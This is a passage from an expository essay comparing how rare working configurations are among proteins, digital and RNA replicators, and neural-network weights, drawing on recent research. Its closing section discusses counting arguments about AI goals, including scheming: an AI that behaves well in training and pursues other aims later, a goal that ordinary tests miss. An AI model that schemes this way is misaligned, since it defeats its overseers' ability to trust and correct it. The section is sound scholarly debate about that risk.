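The two sides need to know what share of single changes leave a protein useful, for its old function or a new one, after a series of changes, each kept by selection, has taken it far from any natural sequence. If that share stays well above 1 in z, working paths can continue for long distances, however rare working proteins are in the whole space. If it falls far below that at the edge of each family, Miller's islands are real and evolution needs some other way to move between them, such as joining existing domains together.

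Long laboratory experiments could measure this. Miller recommends mutating proteins over repeated rounds until the share of tolerated changes levels off, with failed variants removed after each round in some experiments but not in others. Testing the surviving proteins for other activities along the way would show how often new functions appear.

A more direct experiment would take two enzymes that probably share an ancestor but now do different jobs, build sequences between them and test whether each one works. A single working route would show that the pair is connected. Failure to find one would be harder to interpret. Two enzymes that differ at 50 positions have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, mixtures between them, which is too many to test them all, and evolution may have taken a route through amino acids that neither enzyme has today.

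Paths through working proteins cannot explain the first member of a family that had no working ancestor. Its origin depends on how often random sequences catalyze a simple chemical reaction, even badly. Experimenters could look for such sequences in a library like Keefe and Szostak's by selecting for the reaction itself. Finding even a few among 10¹² would put the origin of such enzymes well within reach of blind search, however rare modern β-lactamases are among possible sequences.

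## Whether a first replicator can arise before selection

Selection cannot explain the first replicator, as Yudkowsky conceded when he attributed it to accident. Chance and chemistry had to produce it, so its probability depends directly on what share of possible molecules can replicate. A 300-bit enzyme may have evolved from other working enzymes, but a first replicator that required 300 bits would almost certainly never have appeared.

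Counting everything in a replicator can overestimate how hard it is to find by chance. Adami and LaBar (2015), in *From Entropy to Information*, imagine strings of letters that copy themselves if and only if they contain the word "origins". There are 26⁷, or about 8 billion, strings of seven letters, so the word is a 33-bit target. A random string of a thousand letters is far more likely to contain it than a random string of seven, because the word can start in 994 places. The difficulty depends on how many letters have to be right, and the length of the string is a poor guide to that.

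### A space searched completely

Avida is a computer system in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from 26 kinds, which researchers write as letters. To reproduce, a program has to reserve memory for its offspring, copy its instructions there one by one, and split the copy off.

Adami and LaBar tested a billion random Avida programs of 15 instructions and found 58 that replicated, or about 1 in 17 million. At that rate, a thousand processors that each tested a million programs a second would find a replicator every 17 milliseconds on average. Researchers had assumed that none would turn up by chance, so they usually start Avida with one written by hand. One standard ancestor has 15 instructions. If it were the only replicator among the 26¹⁵ (1.7 × 10²¹) programs of that length, the same processors would need about 50,000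 years to find it.

In *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017) then tested every possible program of eight instructions. Of these 26⁸ programs (about 209 billion), 914 replicate, which is 1 in 228 million, or 28 bits. No program of five, six or seven instructions replicates, so selection could not have built the eight-instruction replicators out of shorter ones. Chance has to supply all the necessary instructions together, as Dembski claims for the flagellum, and it can do so here because the target is only 28 bits.

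The complete list also shows that replicators cluster in a space that evolution has not shaped. Natural proteins may look clustered partly because they descend from one another, but descent cannot explain clusters in a list of all possible programs. An eight-instruction program has 200 neighbours that differ from it in one instruction. All but 20 of the replicators have another replicator as a neighbour, whereas only about one in a million would if they were scattered at random. They form 41 clusters, counting each of the 20 isolated programs as one, and the four largest contain almost three quarters of the replicators.

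The replicators are of two types, called fg and hc after pairs of instructions common in them, and no cluster contains both. C G and colleagues let ten populations evolve from each of the 914 programs, in an environment that rewarded faster copying and the ability to perform logical operations. Almost all the replicators evolved higher fitness, but only the fg type evolved any of the logical operations, and its programs also grew longer. Copying with variation was therefore not enough for new abilities to evolve. In this case, restricting the target to replicators with the characteristic fg instructions adds less than half a bit, because about three quarters of all the replicators contain them.

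When C G and colleagues put all 914 programs in one population, the eventual common ancestor was one of three of the fittest programs in 131 of 200 runs. Competition can therefore largely determine which replicator founds later life if replicators arise often, but if they arise rarely, later life depends on which type happens to come first.

### Biased typewriters

These figures assume that all 26 instructions are equally common. Adami and LaBar counted how often each instruction occurred in their 58 replicators, then generated another billion programs with the instructions at those frequencies. This time 14,495 replicated, 250 times as many, which reduces the target from 24 bits to 16.

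They compare the method to a monkey at a typewriter that produces letters as often as they occur in English. They also derived a formula for the expected gain:

increase in hit rate ≈ 26^(L × (1 − H)),

where L is the length of the program and H measures how even the frequencies are, with 1 for perfectly even. For their replicators H was 0.91, so the formula predicts an increase of 81 times. The real gain was about three times larger, probably because the formula ignores which instructions belong together and where in the program they have to be.

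Uneven frequencies do not always help. If the typewriter never produced the instruction that splits off the offspring, H would fall but no program could replicate. Even frequencies taken from real replicators vary in how much they help. For programs of eight instructions, frequencies from replicators of that length gave 2,300 hits per billion, while those from 15-instruction replicators gave 158. A helpful bias can also leave success very unlikely. English letter frequencies make the first 30 letters of Hamlet's soliloquy 46,700 times as likely, but the odds without that bias are 1 in 3 × 10⁴².

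Adami and LaBar got their helpful frequencies from replicators they had already found, which chemistry could not do. In Dembski's terms, the bias provides eight bits of active information, and he would ask where they came from. One possible source is the unequal rates at which chemical building blocks form. Meteorites and experiments with electric sparks both yield much more of some amino acids than others. Adami and LaBar expect this unevenness to make replicators less likely in many cases, but conditions vary from place to place, and some places may have had a helpful mixture. They also suggest that early catalysts could have changed the supply of building blocks as molecules broke up and formed again. This might have improved the odds over time, but nobody has shown that it happens.

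The best-known bias in RNA copying may well be harmful. RNA is built from four nucleotides, A, C, G and U. Higgs (2026) reports in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* that when RNA strands copy without enzymes, C and G join the new strand much faster than A and U. Researchers try to reduce this bias because they assume that strands made mostly of C and G are less likely to do anything useful.

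### Programs that rewrite one another

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) looked for replicators among random programs that could change each other. Their "soup" held 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so most bytes in a random program did nothing. In each round the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the system rewarded copying, but in 40 percent of the runs replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds.

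Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly through interaction between programs, rather than from lucky starting programs or random mutation. In 1,000 runs of 128 rounds each, replicators took over in three. When the soup contained one handwritten replicator from the start, they took over in 22 percent of runs of that length, so 128 rounds could be enough time for an existing replicator to spread. In long runs without mutation, replicators still took over about half the time.

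A takeover is easier to notice than the first replicator, which may die out before it spreads. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Google, used a test that detects individual replicators. Interacting programs produced the first one after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing whole programs at random, with all byte values equally likely, took about 29 million, so interaction reduced the number needed by a factor of only about six.

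A simple bias in the choice of bytes helped much more. When half of all bytes were instructions, a random search needed only 450,000 programs to find a replicator. It needed 94,000 when the byte with value 64 was also common, because that value helps a program line up its copy with the start of its partner. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, though a replicator can spread only if there are other programs to overwrite.

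This comparison slightly favours random search, since drawing a whole new program changes far more bytes than one interaction does. When only one byte in a hundred changed at a time, to a value drawn from all 256 with equal probability, the search went through 440 million programs and took far longer than the interacting soup. With the best bias in how values were drawn, it went through 990,000. Choosing that bias requires knowing which bytes are instructions, but not which programs replicate, so it is less circular than the bias in Avida.

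| Programs | How the search draws them | One replicator in | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions | All instructions equally likely | 228 million | 28 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | All instructions equally likely | 17 million | 24 |
| Avida, 15 instructions | Frequencies from known replicators | 69,000 | 16 |
| Soup language, 64 bytes | All byte values equally likely | 29 million | 25 |
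| Soup language, 64 bytes | Half the bytes are instructions | 450,000 | 19 |
| Soup language, 64 bytes | Half are instructions or the value 64 | 94,000 | 17 |

The choice of programming language can matter more than any of this. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of program runs. Replicators are possible in SUBLEQ, since handwritten ones often took over when the researchers added them. The shortest one they wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds.

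These experiments show that blind search can find replicators with several interdependent parts, and that a handwritten example can greatly exaggerate the size of the problem. They can't be used to estimate how common replicators are in chemistry, because the frequency of replicators in Avida depends on the instructions people put into its language. One instruction copies a letter and another reserves memory, and the computer supplies the energy and materials. An RNA molecule has to copy through its shape, in water that slowly breaks it down. C G and colleagues accept that chemical replicators are probably rarer than theirs, but expect them to form clusters too, because RNA sequences that fold form clusters in simulations. That is a reasonable guess, but folding is much less demanding than copying.

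### Meyer's calculation

Many researchers think that the first genes were made of RNA. An RNA strand can be a template for a new strand, and it can also fold into a catalyst, called a ribozyme. Stephen Meyer argues for design by claiming that working biological molecules are too rare to have arisen unaided. Higgs describes Meyer's calculation for a protein of 150 amino acids, from the 2009 book *Signature in the Cell*.

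Meyer starts with an estimate, based on Axe's work, that 1 in 10⁷⁴ sequences of that length works. He then adds two requirements. Amino acids can join by the normal bond or by others, and each comes in a left-handed and a right-handed form. If each bond and each form is a coin toss, the chance of a uniform chain falls by another factor of 10⁴⁵ for the bonds and 10⁴⁵ for the handedness. The result is

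10⁷⁴ × 10⁴⁵ × 10⁴⁵ = 10¹⁶⁴ to one against.

For the number of tries he multiplies the particles in the universe, the seconds since the Big Bang and the maximum number of events per second, much as Dembski does for his probability bound:

10⁸⁰ × 10¹⁷ × 10⁴³ = 10¹⁴⁰ tries.

Meyer's number of tries falls short of what is needed by a factor of 10²⁴. Higgs accepts the form of the argument, and even thinks that this number is far too high, since only the early Earth and realistic reaction rates are relevant. He objects that Meyer chose the wrong target. Cells make proteins from instructions in RNA, so the first working sequences were probably RNA, and they may have been short. There are only 4⁴⁵, or about 10²⁷, RNA sequences of 45 nucleotides, and one molecule of each would weigh about 30 tonnes in total.

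### How common ribozymes are

Many of those sequences can do the same job. Experimenters find ribozymes by repeated selection from a library of around 10¹⁵ random strands, a method much like the one Keefe and Szostak used to find their ATP-binding proteins. Higgs estimates that about 1 in 10¹² or 10¹³ random strands is a ribozyme of a given simple kind, such as the hammerhead, which cuts RNA. At that frequency, equivalent to a target of 40 to 43 bits, the library should contain between 100 and 1,000 of them.

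The estimate comes from counting what the folded structure requires. A position that must hold one particular nucleotide has a 1 in 4 chance of being right, and so does a pair of positions that must match. A structure with 24 such requirements would occur about once in 4²⁴ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) strands. But extra nucleotides can often sit between the important parts without doing harm. If this allows a thousand different layouts, the frequency rises to about 1 in 2.8 × 10¹¹.

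The experiments can also find ribozymes that were absent from the starting library. Higgs and Muller (2025), in *Principles of in vitro selection of ribozymes from random sequence libraries*, argue that sequences a few mutations short of the ideal are much more common than perfect ones, and that helpful mutations are likely to occur during the experiment. This makes a usable starting sequence easier to find, but improving it depends on selection by the experimenter.

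Higgs says these results conclusively disprove the claim that working sequences are too rare to form by chance. They disprove it for RNA in a test tube, but a ribozyme that cuts RNA is not a replicator. The more relevant target is a polymerase ribozyme, which builds new strands from a template.

Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found three unrelated polymerases in mixtures totalling about 1.2 × 10¹³ random sequences. They further mutated and trimmed one of them to obtain QT45, which is only 45 nucleotides long, compared with about 150 to 300 for earlier polymerase ribozymes. They estimate that 1 in 10¹⁶ random sequences (53 bits) folds as QT45 does. Their mixtures had only about one chance in 900 of containing such a sequence, so they suspect that polymerases of all kinds are much more common than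 1 in 10¹⁶. Their starting sequence was also a cruder relative of QT45, which probably made it easier to find. Three finds among 1.2 × 10¹³ sequences would suggest a frequency of roughly 1 in 4 × 10¹², or 42 bits.

Even if only 1 in 10¹⁶ random strands of this length has the fold, about a quarter of a milligram of them would contain one copy on average. The number of possible sequences is therefore not a serious obstacle, provided that strands like those in the laboratory formed naturally.

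That is a large proviso, because laboratory strands all have the same handedness and the normal type of bond. If each were a coin toss at every position along the strand, and only uniform strands worked, the target would grow by 88 bits. The quarter of a milligram would become about 8 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or roughly 6 percent of the mass of the oceans. Higgs replies that these problems were solved before ribozymes existed. Strands of mixed handedness are poor templates, so uniform strands would have outcompeted them. Experiments support the point about templates. Simulations also predict that one handedness takes over, but Higgs says that experiments still need to demonstrate this.

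### Copying before ribozymes

A single polymerase could not start replication. It cannot be folded as a catalyst and unfolded as a template at the same time, so it needs a second copy, as well as the complementary strand from which to make more. If two copies of the QT45 fold had to arise by chance side by side, the information required would double to about 106 bits.

Higgs's solution is that RNA was already being copied without enzymes. A strand of almost any sequence can be a template, and strands that last longer or are easier to copy become more common. A simple form of selection could therefore begin before there was a ribozyme, and one copy of a new ribozyme could become many. If he is right, the first replicator was not a rare sequence, and the question becomes how often the early Earth provided the right chemical conditions, which cannot be estimated by counting sequences.

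Experimenters have shown that strands can grow along a template without enzymes, even inside small fatty bubbles called vesicles, but the process is slow and makes many errors. Higgs admits that nobody has clearly demonstrated copying that continues over many generations, or fully explained how it could be accurate enough. One difficulty is that when heat separates two matching strands, they tend to rejoin before new copies can grow. One proposed remedy is a mixture of overlapping fragments, each of which grows a little at a time on the others. In Higgs's simulations, such mixtures could preserve sequence patterns of 12 to 20 nucleotides that form a single hairpin. Even with the most favourable settings, they could barely preserve a 44-nucleotide pattern, about as long as QT45, that contained a hammerhead ribozyme.

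Higgs grades the evidence for each step by his own judgement. He calls it "Very Strong" for the frequency of ribozymes and the existence of polymerases, and "Strong" for the natural formation of RNA and for copying without enzymes, although chemists still disagree about how RNA first formed. He rates the explanations of why life uses RNA and how RNA came to make proteins as "Weak".

The top grade for polymerases is generous if they are judged on whether they can keep replication going. The ribozyme QT45 can make its complementary strand and a copy of itself, but only in separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2 percent after 72 days. To copy itself, it also needed the right three-nucleotide pieces and one ready-made six-nucleotide piece. Gianni and colleagues measured a half-life of about 117 days for QT45 under their standard conditions. At that rate, about a third of the ribozymes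 would break down in 72 days.

Accuracy is a further problem, because faulty copies take up a polymerase's time without helping it. In Higgs's models of a well-mixed solution, faulty copies eventually displace the polymerases. Polymerases can survive if they stay near their own copies, on a surface or inside vesicles, but only up to a certain error rate. In one of his surface simulations, the limit was about 14 percent defective copies. When QT45 made its complementary strand from a mixture of all 64 three-nucleotide pieces, 89 percent of the full-length copies contained at least one error, though some of those might still have worked. Gianni and colleagues calculate that working variants would make up less than 0.5 percent of a QT45 population at its present accuracy of 93 to 94 percent per nucleotide. At 97.4 percent, which a much larger ribozyme has achieved, they would make up about 12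 percent.

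## How rare working neural networks are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its configuration space is the set of all their possible settings. Before training, a computer draws the weights at random, often from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Training then reduces the loss, a score for how badly the network does on a set of examples. In the usual method, gradient descent, the computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in the directions that lower it, and repeats this many times.

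Networks are better test cases than proteins or replicators in one respect, because their default is known. Programmers choose the starting distribution of the weights, whereas biologists and their critics disagree about what mutation or chemistry would produce by default. Researchers can also test networks with random weights, without running the optimizer.

### The odds of drawing a trained model

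Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, calculated how likely randomly drawn weights are to give nearly the same predictions as Pythia 31M, a trained language model with about 31 million weights. The model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or part of one. They counted a draw as a match if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, averaged over 20 passages of text, was below 0.01 nats.

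Scherlis and Belrose measured the region of weight space that meets this condition by starting from the trained weights, picking a random direction and finding how far they could go before the predictions changed too much. In n dimensions, the volume of such a region is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is the distance to the edge. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the edge is 1 percent further away adds 1.01^31,000,000, or about 10^134,000, times as much to the average. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in rare directions where the edge is far away, and a random sample almost always misses them. To find more of these directions, they favoured those in which changing the weights matters less, which they identified from records the training program already keeps, and they corrected the average for this choice. They also weighted each part of the region by its probability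 under the distribution of starting weights.

The fraction of neural networks that work was about 1 in 10^360,000,000, a rarity of 1.2 billion bits. Even the fastest conceivable blind search, using every atom in the universe, could find only networks with a rarity of up to 468 bits.

The figure comes to 39 bits per weight, more than the 16 or 32 that computers normally use to store one. This may be partly because training moves weights to values that the starting distribution almost never produces, and partly because the method still misses much of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose do not know how accurate their estimate is. An average of this kind has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being a million times too large, but it can easily be far too small. The odds remain tiny even with a much looser cutoff. In their measurements, the volume grew roughly as the cutoff raised to the power n/2,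 so loosening the cutoff a hundredfold, to 1 nat, would multiply the volume by 10^31,000,000 and still leave odds of about 1 in 10^329,000,000.

The estimate of 1.2 billion bits covers only one region around one model, so it isn't Pythia's optimization power in Yudkowsky's sense, which counts every network that predicts text at least as well, however it does so. Some of the missing networks are easy to count. Swapping hidden units within a layer doesn't change what the network does, so a layer of 1,000 such units has 1,000! (about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷) equivalent settings. Including these settings for even a hundred such layers would lower the total by less than a million bits. Nobody knows how much volume belongs to networks that predict text equally well in some other way, so the figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on Pythia's optimization power.

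Even if the true number were a thousand times smaller, blind search would have no chance of finding a working network, yet gradient descent, a short rule for moving downhill, found one. Legg's point about simple programs with massive scores fully applies here.

### Guess and check

Many networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so a great many settings of the weights fit equally well. Some of these settings do badly on examples outside the training set, but networks trained by gradient descent usually generalize, meaning that they do well on those examples too. The common explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards the settings that generalize.

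In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed a different explanation, the volume hypothesis, in which the settings that generalize well fill much more of the space than the other settings that fit the training data. They tested it with "guess and check", which draws all the weights at random and repeats until the network fits the training examples. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as those from gradient descent.

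According to Scherlis and Belrose, the architecture (the layout of the network) makes simple functions common in weight space, much as development makes symmetric bodies common among random genomes. The optimizer then only has to lower the loss without unfairly favouring some low-loss regions over others. They doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training picks every setting of the weights exactly in proportion to its probability, but endorse a weaker version based on comparing whole regions.

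They also tested whether a network that generalizes worse occupies a smaller region. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by adding an incentive to do badly on certain held-out images. Both fitted the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalized worse, and by the end of training its region was smaller. This agrees with the hypothesis, though the test compared the regions around two particular networks, not the total space that good and bad networks fill.

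Drawing random networks until one fits the data works only on tiny problems. If a random network's answers were pure chance, it would get all 32 yes-or-no labels right about once in 4.3 billion draws. For 600 images with ten possible labels each, the odds would be 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰. Real random networks do better because simple functions are common among them, but not by enough to make large problems feasible.

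When guess and check works, the size of the target also determines how much data it needs. Suppose random weights compute the right function once in a million draws, which makes it a 20-bit target. On average, guess and check then tries at most about a million networks. A network that gets a tenth of all cases wrong has a probability of 0.9¹⁷⁶, or about 1 in 110 million, of getting 176 random examples all right. With that much data, the chance that a network this bad or worse passes before the right function turns up is less than 1 percent. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the target's size in bits, and the number of weights doesn't enter the calculation. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trace this reasoning to two papers from 2024, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues.

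This shows only that guess and check can generalize. The first experiments disagreed on whether it generalizes as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in 2024 and found that guess and check did clearly worse. They attributed the earlier result to details of how Chiang and colleagues had set up the weights and the loss. They also found that widening the networks helped gradient descent but not guess and check.

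### A case where gradient descent is necessary

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that width can do this. Their task is to reconstruct an unknown table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. Their experiments used 15 measurements of a table with 25 entries. Fifteen measurements are too few to determine an arbitrary table, but every row of this one was a multiple of the same row, which leaves only nine free numbers. Instead of an ordinary network, they used a product of several matrices, whose width is the size of the inner matrices.

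As the width grows, the entries of a random product behave more and more like independent draws. A product that matches all 15 measurements is then no more likely to match the rest of the table than one that doesn't. Häggström's searcher, who turns over cards in a well-shuffled deck, is in the same position. Gradient descent does not have this problem. An earlier theorem guarantees that it recovers the table in the simplest version of the task, with two matrices and suitable measurements, if it starts from small enough weights.

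Alexander and colleagues proved that depth has the opposite effect. As depth grows, the chance that guess and check fails to generalize falls at least as fast as 1/depth. This is because multiplying many random matrices together and rescaling the result tends to make its rows multiples of one another, which is what this task requires.

The second theorem offers limited reassurance. Deep matrix products succeed because their default distribution happens to favour the right kind of table, and the proof covers only that kind. The two theorems also use different starting distributions, and a product of matrices is much simpler than a real network. But the first theorem is enough to refute the volume hypothesis as a universal law.

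### More data, smaller gap

Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a technique from molecular simulation, and reached the opposite conclusion. In many of their models, the typical network with a low training loss generalized at least as well as one trained by gradient descent.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the smallest of their three designs has 2^75,958 possible settings. Their program moved through these settings by flipping a few weights at a time, avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They worked out how many networks have each combination from how strongly the program had to avoid it.

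The table gives results for that smallest design on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, each with ten categories. "Typical random fit" is the most common test accuracy among all settings that get every training image right.

| Task | Training images | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
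| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

In most of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, the accuracy gap between gradient descent and the typical random fit narrowed with more data. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data is scarce. That is reasonable, but for digits it depends on measuring the gap as a difference in accuracy. The ratio of errors rose, with the typical random fit making 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Six hundred images are only 1 percent of the standard training set for digits, and the researchers caution that their networks differ from ordinary ones, whose weights vary continuously.

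Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Much of the ability to generalize comes from the architecture and the data, since randomly sampled networks that fit the training data also generalize. In these experiments, gradient descent improved generalization a good deal further.

### Random changes to a trained model

Guess and check draws every weight afresh. Evolution and engineering seldom work like that, because they mostly modify things that already work. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried the equivalent for language models. They took models that had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and added a little random noise to all the weights at once. They then measured

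solution density = probability that the score after a random change ≥ the old score + a chosen margin.

In one family of models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, the share of small random weight changes that improved the model rose steadily with size. Almost none helped the small models, but improvements were so common around the large ones that Gan and Isola call the neighbourhood a thicket. On some tasks, most random changes raised the score, so it takes less than one bit to specify an improvement. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others.

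They turned this into a training method. It makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of the model, keeps the 50 that do best on practice problems, and has those 50 vote on each new answer. Choosing the best 50 of 5,000 takes only 6.6 bits of selection. Yet the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers step by step, with the same amount of training computation. The comparison somewhat favors the voting method, because the reinforcement-learning models answered only once, and voting improves them too.

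Without pretraining, the method scored close to zero at every size. With pretraining, it failed on a model with 0.1 billion weights, helped a little at 0.5 billion and helped much more from around 1.5 billion. A toy experiment suggests that variety in the pretraining matters as well. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves and then tested them on a straight line. Random changes to an untrained network had hardly any effect. When the network had been trained on many kinds of curve, the changes produced many different continuations, some of them very good. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so it gained nothing from the changes.

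Some of the improvements are shallow. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19.0 percentage points from putting answers in the format the marking program required, and 12.3 from solving problems it had previously got wrong. In 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio concluded that some standard test problems were too easy because random guessing solved them, and that criticism partly applies here.

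### The same gains without changing the weights

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) poses a more serious challenge. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains, then repeated the experiment without changing the weights. A language model scores every possible next token and, in this setting, picks the one with the highest score. For each version of the model, they added a fixed set of random numbers to these scores, which gave that version lasting preferences for some tokens over others. Selection and voting stayed the same.

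On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-weight model got 63.3 percent right by itself. Choosing from 1,000 random versions of the model raised this to 74.7 percent when the versions differed in their weights, and to 81.3 percent when they differed only in their output scores. In a larger comparison, with 5,000 versions for each method, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better in three. Selection was often unnecessary. A vote among many answers from the unaltered model, generated with some randomness, got 77.7 percent of the same competition problems right. Selection mattered more for weak models, whose wrong answers can outvote the right ones.

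Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains, with no need for a thicket of experts in weight space. They add that such a thicket may still exist, and their language experiments stop at models with 7 billion weights. Their result does not undermine the measurements of solution density, which concern single altered models without voting. But it casts doubt on the word "expert", because if random preferences among tokens work as well, many of the changed weights may do little more than shift such preferences.

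Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They adapted 18 language models to new tasks by learning one fixed vector per layer and adding it to the model's internal state. This raised average accuracy from 62.0 to 74.6 percent, as much as a standard method with far more adjustable numbers. Because the vectors were the same for every question, they argue that the pretrained model already had the skill and only needed to be moved into a state where it would use it. Random changes sometimes have the same effect by chance. Their random search found improvements that lasted on new examples in 17 percent of cases for the behaviours that could be produced by the widest range of vector directions and strengths, but in none for those with only a narrow range.

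They also tested one model at successive stages of pretraining. Adaptation could not bring out skills the model had not yet learned. On harder tasks, such as science questions, it did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been trained on about 105 billion tokens.

Whichever account is right, a search that starts near earlier optimized work has very different odds from one that starts from nothing. The odds against drawing a whole language model at random have no bearing on whether the next change to it will help. The same was true of β-lactamases, which are rare among all sequences but have many working neighbours. For anything that arose by modification, the relevant bits are those needed to reach it from its predecessor. The predecessor still needs explaining, and here it came from pretraining by gradient descent. There are also signs of a limit, since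 Gan and Isola found that the gains levelled off with larger models and more random changes. They suspect that really new skills lie outside the thicket, where working solutions may again be rare.

### Counting possible goals

Some writers use the same kind of counting to predict what goals advanced AI systems will have. Yudkowsky has long argued that human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* sets out a typical version: a superintelligent AI will have one of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of these are compatible with human survival. Unless training strongly favours that fraction, the AI will probably have a goal outside it.

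The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a related argument about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, while a trustworthy system's goals have to fall within a narrow range.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalize. For any set of training examples, the functions that fit the examples but fail on everything else vastly outnumber those that fit the examples and are also right on new data.

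The experiments on digits show how badly such a count can go wrong. If all ways of labelling the 10,000 test images were equally likely, the chance of getting at least 75 percent of them right would be about 1 in 2^17,000. Yet among the weight settings that fit 600 training images, 75 percent is the most common test result, and gradient descent played no part in this result. Treating all functions as equally likely gives a very different answer from treating all weight settings as equally likely, and only the second assumption has anything to do with how people make networks.

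Belrose and Pope conclude that nobody should assign equal probabilities to goals just because they lack information. If one does, the answer depends on what one chooses to count, as with the metal cubes. They also doubt that a network has a goal hidden behind its behaviour. Without one, there would be nothing to count. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments with the creationist ones about proteins. The comparison is fair to anyone who treats the fraction of goals that are acceptable as the probability of getting an acceptable one, but not to those who say only that good goals are a small fraction of the possible ones and ask what in the training process would produce one, as Yudkowsky does in reasoning about the Corolla.

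The best reply to Belrose and Pope drops the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls a hazy counting argument, which assigns no exact probabilities. He thinks so many different goals would lead a model to behave well in training that we should take seriously the chance that training produces a bad one. Networks' success on new examples is weak evidence against this, because those examples usually come from the same source as the training data. A good score on them is about equally probable whether the model is trustworthy or scheming, so it barely changes the odds of either. Researchers also spent decades finding ways to avoid overfitting, a fault that shows up on any fresh test, and they would have a much harder time finding ways to avoid one that appears only when nobody is testing.

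Networks sometimes learn the wrong thing in a way that ordinary tests miss. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right as before. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels largely fixed this. Proponents of the argument can point out that the training data did not distinguish the two goals and the agent learned the unintended one, while critics can reply that a small amount of the right data largely corrected it, once people knew what to vary.

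Belrose and Pope are right that a count of possible goals gives no probability, and the reply is right that generalization on ordinary tests does not show which goals training favours. To settle the matter by measurement, researchers would have to estimate how much of the weight space that training can reach belongs to networks that behave well in training and badly later. The poisoned image classifier is a crude example of such a network, and it occupied a smaller region than the normal classifier. But even if each such region were 1,000 bits smaller than a normal one, together they would take up more volume if there were 2¹⁰⁰¹ times as many, and nobody has counted them.
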